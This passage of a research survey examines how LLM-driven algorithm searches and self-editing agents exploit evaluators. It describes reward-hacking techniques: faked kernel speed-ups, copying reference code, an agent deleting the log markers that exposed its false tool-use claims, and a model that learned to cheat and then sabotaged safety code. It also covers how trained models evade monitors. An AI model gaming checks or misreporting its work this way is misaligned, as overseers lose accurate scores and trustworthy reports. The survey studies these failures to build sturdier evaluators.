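The judges saw only the problem statement and the final code. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case of reward hacking and wrongly flagged one honest submission. On ambiguous problems, it missed two cases and wrongly flagged two honest submissions. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add little.

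The result for judges rests on very few cases. Human reviewers confirmed 12 instances of reward hacking among the submissions used to test the judges, and the agents' percentages imply that only about four of these were on clearly specified problems. Catching all four rules out only miss rates above 53%, by the formula used earlier for passed tests. The reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so they could easily have missed an exploit that no automatic method flagged.

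Judges do much worse on more varied material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests them on 517 records of long coding sessions, 249 of them honest, covering 54 kinds of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several. The score penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms. A language model wrote the records under instructions to make the exploits subtle, so they are probably harder to judge than records from a typical search. Contest programs, which are short and have an exact specification, are probably easier to judge than most.

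### Why hidden tests mattered more for kernels

Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, call hidden tests essential. In KernelBench-Verified, such tests alone changed the result on 11.6% of the problems. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark's inputs are never negative, so the kernel returned its input unchanged and recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

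The difference comes largely from how the two groups made their tests. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random part of the same suite as the visible ones. They expose a program that memorized the visible answers, but not one that exploits a pattern common to the whole suite. The ReLU kernel would pass any number of new tests drawn the same way, since none would contain a negative number. Zhang and colleagues caught it by multiplying the inputs by −1. Changing the shapes of the inputs would not have worked, because the kernel computed ReLU correctly for every shape except the benchmark's.

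The tasks also differ, since a wrong index in a kernel is harder to spot than a list of copied answers in a contest program. The two language models that reviewed Zhang and colleagues' 453 fast kernels agreed that six were suspect and disagreed about 42 others. KernelBench also shows the model the code that generates the test inputs, so the model can learn that the inputs are never negative. After Zhang and colleagues removed this information for the four kernels they had confirmed were faulty and had the models write new ones, none of the earlier exploits still worked.

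In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues wanted to detect cheating, so they counted it as a false alarm when an honest program failed a held-out test because it was too slow. Someone who needs a working algorithm would be right to reject that program. NIST similarly holds that, in evaluations generally, a violation of the evaluator's intent matters whether or not the model meant it. Held-out tests are therefore more useful for an algorithm search than EvilGenie suggests, particularly if they differ from the search's inputs in ways that real inputs might.

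### One agent attacks and another repairs

People usually repair an evaluator after somebody has exploited it. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues automated this repair with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets up to three attempts per round to score highly without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the evaluator's code for most of the process, and fixers working on different tasks share general repairs.

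The hacker and fixer both used Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models, which could not see the code. Some attacks started from a published exploit, while others came with no hint:

| Evaluator and type of attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
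| KernelBench, no hint, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76.1% | 65.2% |

Terminal Bench consists of varied tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, and the figures cover 77 of them. Its lower success rate is unsurprising, because KernelBench uses the same evaluator for every problem in the group tested, and a single repair can protect them all. Some Terminal Bench tasks cannot be repaired at this level. One requires the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but in the test environment the result looks the same as deleting it.

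The attacks on KernelBench were new to the loop, and the loop's hacker also found exploits that the stronger model had not. For example, the hacker located the reference program in memory and made that program do extra work before each timed run. This produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times, because the score divides the reference's time by the candidate's. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 attempts without a hint used this trick.

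The 0% figures are still weaker evidence than they seem of how the repaired evaluators would perform in an algorithm search. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs on each repaired evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to their scores, whereas a search gets a score after every candidate. They also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12. A false speed-up of 1.3 would count as a failure, although a search could easily select it and people would find it more believable. Even for the kinds of attack tested, zero successes in 49 attacks rule out only success rates above about 6%.

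### Honest solutions that fail a stricter check

The KernelBench evaluator that the loop first produced stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the reference program, which never uses the standard PyTorch tool for compiling custom kernels, so the loop did not detect that a repair had blocked this tool. They later showed the fixer one honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The final evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped every attack.

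Relaxing an evaluator can also reopen it to attack. Zhong and colleagues applied the same relaxation to the fifth-round version. It then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels, up from 0%, but 61% of Gemini's attacks without a hint also succeeded, up from 0%. Only the later versions had enough other protection to stay secure. Anyone who loosens a check should therefore rerun the attacks as well as the honest solutions.

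An average acceptance rate can hide a bias against one style of programming. Before the relaxation, the eleventh-round version of the evaluator accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels but only 22% of Claude's. Claude tended to set up its own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, which stopped working because the evaluator ran each trial in a new thread. Gemini mostly used the connection that PyTorch provides. A similar bias could be harmful in a search for new algorithms, because a new idea is likely to use code that the evaluator's author did not anticipate. If the evaluator rejects an unusual candidate, the search may never produce it again, whereas it would soon replace an ordinary one.

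On Terminal Bench, the fall from 76.1% to 65.2% means the repaired evaluators rejected about one in seven honest solutions that would previously have passed. In one task, the agent had to repair a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared solutions with the reference program's exact calculations, which blocked false results but also rejected solutions that used a legitimate variation of the method. The solver tries each repaired task only once, so a repair that rejects 10% of honest solutions still has a 90% chance of approval. Rerunning a collection of honest solutions, written in different styles, after each repair would detect wrongful rejections more reliably.

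### Vesper's second agent

Vesper's second agent reads each candidate after scoring and removes any it suspects of exploiting the evaluator from the pool of possible parents. On the 26-circle problem, it flagged about 8% of the candidates written by gpt-5.2-codex, or 17% when the writing agents could consult a record of earlier attempts. It flagged none of those written by the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but their comparison covers only two models on one task.

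The review clearly kept false scores out of the results. Without it, the highest recorded score was at least 10 billion, which is impossible. The review's effect on the search is less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but the best valid packing summed to 2.63599 with or without it. When the agents could consult earlier attempts, the result was slightly worse with the review (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).

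Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 only when they reported the results, so exploits stayed in the pool during the runs without review and could become parents of new candidates. The search still found an excellent packing. The review also used part of the token budget, and the number of candidates fell from 452 to 338. Each setting had only two runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit or a drawback of review.

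For circles, the exact check described earlier would work better than a reviewing agent, and it doesn't need a language model. A reviewing agent makes more sense for kernels, because no quick exact check covers every way to produce a false timing. Lin and colleagues also combined a reviewing agent with automatic checks for kernels.

### Candidates that cannot break the rules

An evaluator does not need to detect invalid outputs if candidates cannot produce them. In FunSearch's cap set program, for example, the candidate only ranks the lists. Peng and colleagues do the same for bin packing, where their candidates score only the bins with enough room for the next item, so no bin can overflow.

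*From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) applies the idea to telecommunications networks. A candidate decides which requests to handle first and which routes to prefer. A trusted program lists the possible routes, excludes those that are too slow, and accepts a route only if every link on it has enough spare capacity. If no link is overloaded at the start, no request can overload one, whatever the candidate prefers. This guarantee assumes that the recorded capacities and delays are correct, that the trusted program has no bugs, and that the candidate cannot alter the network's state.

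The proof guarantees validity but not quality. On 150 held-out cases, the evolved rule averaged 0.958 on a measure of how much high-priority traffic it carried. Random search with the same budget reached 0.952, and a simple rule that serves the highest priority first reached 0.940. The experiment tuned ten numbers and used no language model, so it supports the design but doesn't show that a language model would find better rules.

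Restricting candidates can also exclude good solutions. The restriction in the cap set program excludes no cap set, because a function that ranks a set's members first will build that set. In the network, the trusted program considers only a limited number of routes per request, so a candidate cannot choose a better route outside that group.

The same approach can prevent some kinds of leakage. Patel and Patel let candidates use booking records only through functions that calculate each hotel's booking rate from other groups of searches. They chose this method after a common alternative, leaving out only the record in question, failed. Suppose a site showed a hotel ten times and people booked it three times. The rate over the other nine searches is 2/9 if the omitted search ended in a booking and 3/9 if it did not, so the rate reveals the answer the model is supposed to predict. A model trained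 on such rates scored 0.13 lower on the accuracy scale.

### Does every check need another check?

An evaluator that can be wrong needs a check, and that check can be wrong too. A sceptic could conclude that no number of added checks can certify anything.

This objection is strong when each new check is as complicated as the thing it checks. A language model that reviews programs is far more complicated than the programs, and optimizing against it can make it less reliable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a model trained against such monitors learned to evade even accurate ones, so robustness may matter more than initial accuracy. Repeated repairs can also make an evaluator harder to understand. The final KernelBench evaluator from the hacker-fixer loop has six layers of protection, with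 contributions from fixers on 13 tasks.

An exact check greatly reduces how much people have to trust. For the 48-multiplication scheme, they need to trust only a short checking program. Anyone who distrusts that program can write another one in a different language and run it on a different computer. A false scheme would then be accepted only if both programs made an error that hid the same fault. Some doubt remains, but it concerns simple arithmetic rather than the search. Lean's small proof checker limits what people have to trust in the same way. In both cases, a person still has to confirm that the equations or the formal statement express the intended problem.

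When no exact check exists, real test results can serve as a partial substitute. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes lightweight evaluators for tasks whose real tests take too many resources to run often. The system fits each evaluator's adjustable numbers to an archive of real results and shows the model where the evaluator ranked candidates wrongly. A new real result can therefore expose a bad evaluator, however convincing its code looks. But the archive covers only tested candidates, and a search tends to move towards new ones. The winner still needs its own real test, as Google's scheduling rule had in production.

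People also have to decide what the task permits, because the code alone can't show what the user wants. In Zhang and colleagues' review, two of the six kernels that both judges flagged contained loops that work only up to the benchmark's dimensions. Zhang and colleagues accepted these loops as a standard optimization, but someone who needed a kernel for any size would have to reject them.

Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to read, but they also affect which errors people see. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand only the six kernels that both judges flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight more, which they describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance. To check every kernel that either judge flagged, they would have had to read 48 of the 453.

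## When the search improves the model or agent that runs it

The searches described so far improve the candidates but leave the language model that writes them unchanged. Other systems change more than the candidates, and people tend to call them all self-improving. ThetaEvolve trains the model during the search, as does TTT-Discover, the system presented in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel for training Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

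| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Who wrote the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, ordinary search | Candidates | Model and search procedure | The user |
| ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover | Candidates and model | Training method and search procedure | The researchers or a contest's organizers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model and the rule for choosing agents | The authors of two coding benchmarks |
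| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Software that trains later models | The model running the search | Google's researchers |

People wrote the evaluator in every row, so each system can improve only in ways that somebody else's score measures.

### Training the model during the search

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. AlphaEvolve never changes them, so a good idea from early in a run affects later candidates only if the search procedure puts it in a prompt. TTT-Discover changes the weights after every batch of attempts. In each of 50 steps, it picks eight starting points from its stored solutions, and the model writes 64 new attempts from each. The evaluator scores all 512, and training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the best ones. A run produces 25,600 attempts and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

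Reinforcement learning normally raises the average reward, because people will keep using the trained model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one excellent solution and use the model only to find it, so they weight an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR). With β = 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 1. The system adjusts β during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one has little effect once improvements become tiny.

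They compared the results with 25,600 independent samples from the same model without training:

| Problem | Better | Best earlier result | Samples, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
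| Matrix kernel on an A100 GPU, microseconds | lower | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |

The difference is largest for the kernel. TTT-Discover's kernel took less than half as long as the best human entry in a public competition, while the best kernel sampled without training took twice as long as that entry. On the Erdős problem, sampling alone beat the earlier record. On a second kernel, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. The comparison also overstates the contribution of training, because the independent samples could not build on earlier solutions.

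*ThetaEvolve* isolates the effect of training by running the same search with and without it. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, three runs on the 26 circles averaged a sum of radii of 2.35 with training and 2.10 without it, although the untrained runs had three times as many steps. The best run with training reached 2.5225, still below the packing based on a five-by-five grid. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the averages were 2.635984 with training and 2.635954 without it. The evaluator's tolerance can add up to 0.000026 to a sum of radii, which could account for most of that difference. Training still helped the larger model on other problems, such as the third autocorrelation inequality, where the best bound improved from 1.508 to 1.493.

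ThetaEvolve tested whether a trained model had only memorized tricks for its own problem. The small model, after 150 training steps on the circle problem, was run without further training on problems it had not seen. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's, and often as good as those of models trained on the new problems. Rewarding the model only for submitting properly formatted changes worked no better than no training. The small model therefore seems to have learned something general about improving programs. However, all the problems were mathematical optimization tasks with similar prompts, so the result may not extend to other tasks, such as finding scheduling rules.

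A newer model can make such training unnecessary. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran AgentDiscover on TTT-Discover's tasks without any training, and it did better on every task where they could compare the two. On the first autocorrelation inequality, it reached 1.50274. But AgentDiscover used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which are far stronger than gpt-oss-120b, and it had web access on that problem. Nobody outside the companies that make those models can train their weights directly. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a possible compromise, which is to train only a small model that suggests what to try and have a larger, fixed model write the code.

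### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent examines the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on a coding benchmark. If the agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked.

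After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing and for handling long contexts. The SWE-bench experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the whole gain came from using the same model more effectively.

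The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark results instead. This makes the system feasible, but a change that helps on the benchmark may do harm elsewhere.

The case for calling this self-improvement is that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. The full system beat a version in which the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the later agents are better at modifying agents. But an agent could get better at repairing faults that someone has described without getting better at inventing useful new tools. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel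 Machine, guides its search with a measure based on a whole line of descendants. There would be little reason to do this if an agent's own score reliably predicted the quality of the agents it can produce.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change the rule that picks agents from the archive. Some later systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.

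### How a 23% faster kernel saves 1% of training time

Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. A kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that fit into a chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for a rule that chooses the tile size. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real TPUs, using half of the shapes collected from the kernel's users. The researchers kept the other half for a final test. A bad rule could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its results wrong, because the rule affects only how the work is divided.

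The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that Google's experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The earlier formula for the effect of one operation on a whole program connects the two figures. If s is the kernel's share of the training time, the saving is

s(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187s.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives s = 0.053, so the kernel must have taken roughly 5% of the training time. The reported 1% could have been rounded from anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the share could be between about 3% and 8%.

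A 1% saving is worth a lot on hardware as expensive as Google's, but speeding up this kernel can save only so much. Even a kernel that took no time would cut training time by only about 5%. A second speed-up of 23% would save just 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel would by then be a smaller part of the total.

The faster kernel saves about 1% of training time in every run that uses it, but this saving does not compound by itself. Finishing Gemini's training a day earlier does not improve the next search for a kernel. That search would improve only if Google used the time saved to produce a stronger model, and that model found improvements the old one would have missed.

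### Whether the gains compound

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how AI development could nevertheless accelerate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. If a company hands much of its research to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, does even more of the work and brings forward the one after that. The argument has three premises:

1. Automated search and other AI work speed up the production of better models.
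2. Better models are better at that work.
3. Further improvements remain to be found, at a cost that does not rise too quickly.

All three premises can be true without the gains growing. Suppose one round of improvements makes development 1% faster, and each round gains r times as much as the one before. If r = 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, never adding up to more than 2%. If r = 1, each round adds 1%, and development is twice as fast after about 70 rounds. The gains grow only if r is above 1. The premises therefore have to hold strongly enough to push r above 1, and evidence that AI helps at all does not show that they do.

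**AI speeds up the production of models.** The Gemini kernel is a small, well-measured example. The largest estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

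Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, so the estimate is evidence for the first premise in general but provides little evidence about what a search with an automated evaluator contributes.

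The limit on the Gemini kernel also applies to research as a whole. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work took half of the researchers' time, even instant, free coding could only double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and researchers may find ways to replace the other work with abundant code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that agents help more with some tasks than others. The company's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such workplace data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

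**Better models are better at the work.** This is well supported where a program can score the result. AlphaEvolve's results improved with the underlying model, whereas the older FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a stronger model also improves AgentDiscover's search strategy, but they have not compared models on the same task. Outside algorithm search, the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found rapid improvement on tasks relevant to AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. It originally found that the length of task models can complete was doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon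 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models did much worse on the tasks in the update that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations matters for the compounding argument because every search in this field starts with an evaluator. If models cannot write good evaluators, faster search will help only where people have supplied them. But evaluating an AI model is harder than checking circles for overlaps, so models may still be able to write many of the evaluators that an algorithm search needs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar divide, with faster progress on measures of programming and mathematics and no clear sign of it elsewhere.

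The best small-scale evidence that further improvements remain is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of only 4.4% each (1.044⁸² is about 33). Modest gains can accumulate when people keep finding new parts of a process to improve.

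METR gave six models the 78th record and up to $10,000 per run to improve it. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. So improvements were still available after 78 records, but these models found few of them, and newer models may well find more.

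At Anthropic, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion. A single problem can run out of improvements. Once someone has found the best packing of 26 circles, r is zero for every later search on that problem. AI development will not run out in the same way, because it has many parts and new chips and model designs keep adding more. It is still unclear whether improvements will become harder to find faster than models get better at finding them.

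None of this evidence measures r. If AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic once, the pace could stay at that level for years, or the doubling could be the first of several. A longer series of measurements that includes hard-to-score tasks could distinguish these cases.

### When an exploit becomes a habit

If the model's weights are fixed, an exploit exists only in the search's stored candidates and notes, so deleting those and repairing the evaluator removes it. If the search also uses scores to train the model, an exploit that scores well changes the weights and makes the model more likely to try it again, possibly on other tasks.

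ThetaEvolve therefore requires an "unhackable evaluator", which a person has to design. Even experts can get this wrong. The ThetaEvolve team corrected several errors in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality. These errors had made the evaluator score a somewhat different problem from the intended one.

*Kevin* (2025) gives the clearest account of how training reinforces an exploit. Its researchers trained language models to write GPU kernels for KernelBench. A wrong kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch's. In the basic version of the training, the model writes 16 kernels for a problem, and each score S becomes an advantage,

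A = (S − mean) / standard deviation,

calculated over the 16 scores. Training makes code with a positive advantage more likely and code with a negative one less likely.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often called the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Suppose it does this once and its 15 genuine attempts fail. The call to the reference is correct and as fast as the reference, so it scores 1.3. Its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each genuine attempt gets −0.26. The advantage would be the same if the call had scored only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Training pushes the model towards the exploit more strongly when the model is worse at the real task.

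Now suppose a better model writes eight correct kernels that run at half PyTorch's speed and score 0.8 each, along with one copy and seven failures. The copy's advantage falls to 1.9, and each of the eight kernels gets an advantage of 0.7. Training now reinforces those kernels too, though it still favours the copy. This fits what happened when the researchers switched to a model with 32 billion parameters. Copying became less of a problem, but on tasks with several operations the model rewrote only the easy ones and left PyTorch to handle the ones that needed the most computation. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

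With that rule in place, training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, measured on 100 tasks that the model had not trained on. The average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. Any exploit that the researchers had missed might also have carried over to new tasks.

*Kevin* resembles algorithm search because it used the same kind of evaluator. The main difference is that *Kevin* produced a model for repeated use, whereas TTT-Discover keeps one solution and discards the model. If that solution passes an independent check, a bad habit in the discarded model does no lasting harm, although it may have wasted the run. Someone who reuses the model for other problems, as ThetaEvolve's results would encourage, could carry over the bad habit along with the skill.

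A trained search can also learn to use whatever the evaluator allows. TTT-Discover's winning kernels store intermediate results as 16-bit numbers. The competition's organizers confirmed that this was within the rules but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that an exploit can persist without any training. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. In a small separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to correct this, and scored agents with a function that looked for markers in their logs. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions, and received a perfect score because the function could no longer detect false claims. Any agent descended from it would inherit the change. The researchers found the change by reading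 the edits, which is much easier than finding a habit in a model's weights. One case does not show how often such edits occur, but an algorithm search that lets agents edit their own tools or logging could fail in the same way.

Comparing related models gives some idea of how much training contributes to cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in 2026, gives agents multistep tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or altering a function used in the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, but trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning with automatic scores, mostly on mathematics and programming. We would expect this difference if such training teaches models to exploit evaluators. But V3 also learned from examples of good answers and from human preferences, which may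 have made it more likely to follow instructions, so training on automatic scores may not explain the whole difference. The tasks were also ordinary office and programming work, with no long search for a better algorithm.

A learned exploit may also affect behaviour unrelated to scores. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable. For example, a program could exit early with a code that made the tests appear to have passed. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse in situations not included in the training. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

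When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This suggests that the model had generalized from breaking rules rather than from the exploits themselves.

The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment, but not how likely this is in an algorithm search. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks, taught the model about the exploits beforehand, and trained it on many tasks. TTT-Discover, by contrast, trains for 50 steps on one problem, often with an evaluator that is hard to exploit. AlphaEvolve's ordinary search cannot cause this effect directly because it does not change the model's weights. It could do so indirectly if a company later trained a new model on the programs and scores from its searches without first removing the exploits.

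## Which problems the method can solve

This kind of search suits problems that meet four conditions: a program can score every result, scoring takes few enough resources that the search can do it hundreds of times, partial progress raises the score, and a program of moderate length can produce a good solution. Some problems that fail one of these conditions can be reformulated to meet it, but the method does not work for others.

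### What the search needs from a problem

The method needs a score that a machine can compute, and this requirement excludes more problems than any other. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that require manual experiments, so AlphaEvolve can't search for a stronger glue unless a simulation can replace the laboratory tests.

Even a score that measures the goal perfectly can be too slow or expensive to compute. Cheng and colleagues spent eight hours and at most $10 on 300 candidates for a program that repairs faulty network measurements. If each evaluation had taken ten hours and cost $300, the same search would have taken 125 days and cost $90,000. Running the evaluations in parallel would save time but not money. The language model also costs money, though an easy problem may not need a strong one. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound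 for a few dollars, using a model whose output cost about a thirtieth as much as the stronger alternative's. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Even when scoring is fast and exact, the score may not reflect partial progress. For example, an evaluator that multiplies two proposed factors of a 300-digit number rejects every wrong pair equally. Scoring pairs by how close their product comes to the target would be misleading. For 8,051, which is 83 × 97, the pair 7 and 1,150 would score almost perfectly because their product is 8,050, although neither number is close to a factor. It would be better to evolve a factoring program and score it by the size of the numbers it can factor in a minute. That score can rise gradually, but it may never reach 300 digits.

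Georgiev and colleagues made a similar change when they looked for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, stays the same while two cylinders move closer together, so they used a score that depended on the distances. This made the search faster and more successful. For the problem of spheres touching a central one, they fixed the number of outer spheres and added up the overlaps. If the spheres have radius 1, two centres at a distance d below 2 add 2 − d to the total, and a valid arrangement has a total of zero. Rounding usually prevents an exact zero, so they looked for totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that a valid arrangement exists nearby.

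The method requires a program of moderate length, but in search mode the program only has to find the object, not describe it, so a short program can produce a complicated object. For example, AlphaEvolve's best function for the second autocorrelation inequality has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot.

### AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. A match is often the best possible result. For example, mathematicians have proved that in eight dimensions at most 240 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, so the known arrangement of 240 cannot be improved. The researchers picked problems on which a better construction would count as progress, so these rates do not apply to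 mathematics in general.

The later study by Georgiev and colleagues covers 67 problems and is more complete because it includes problems they tried only briefly and reports the failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most problems and improved it on several.

AlphaEvolve failed to improve on the best known difference basis by itself. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference between two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6, since its differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. This example gives 16/6, or about 2.667, and the previous best set, with 128 members and n = 6,166, gave 2.6571. AlphaEvolve beat that with 2.6390, but only after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical algebraic construction.

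### What expert hints contribute

A much smaller hint was enough for Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a plane with q² points, whose coordinates come from a finite number system with q elements. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The whole plane qualifies, so the question is how many points one can leave out.

When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to build sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 10,201, that is about 94,000 points compared with 1.03 million, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how to do it. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found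 several that matched the known size.

The hint may have worked because it indicated that the model's current approach was inadequate, or because it led the model to recall a published construction from its training data. Either way, somebody had to know the answer already. On an open problem, a user can suggest a target but cannot honestly say that anyone has reached it.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a Nikodym set built from complicated surfaces that Deep Think could hardly analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added a random element, and obtained a better construction than any previously known.

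Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. This is an observation from their own work, not a controlled comparison, but the cases of difference bases and Nikodym sets support it. Hints can also do harm. When Cheng and colleagues added a hint about batching to a search for a transaction scheduler, the search settled on worse designs. Without the hint, it found a policy that was 30% faster.

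Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. This is a reasonable summary of their results, but it is difficult to test because people tend to judge how deep an insight was only after seeing the solution, and they could then say that any problem AlphaEvolve solved, even a famous one, must have been within reach.

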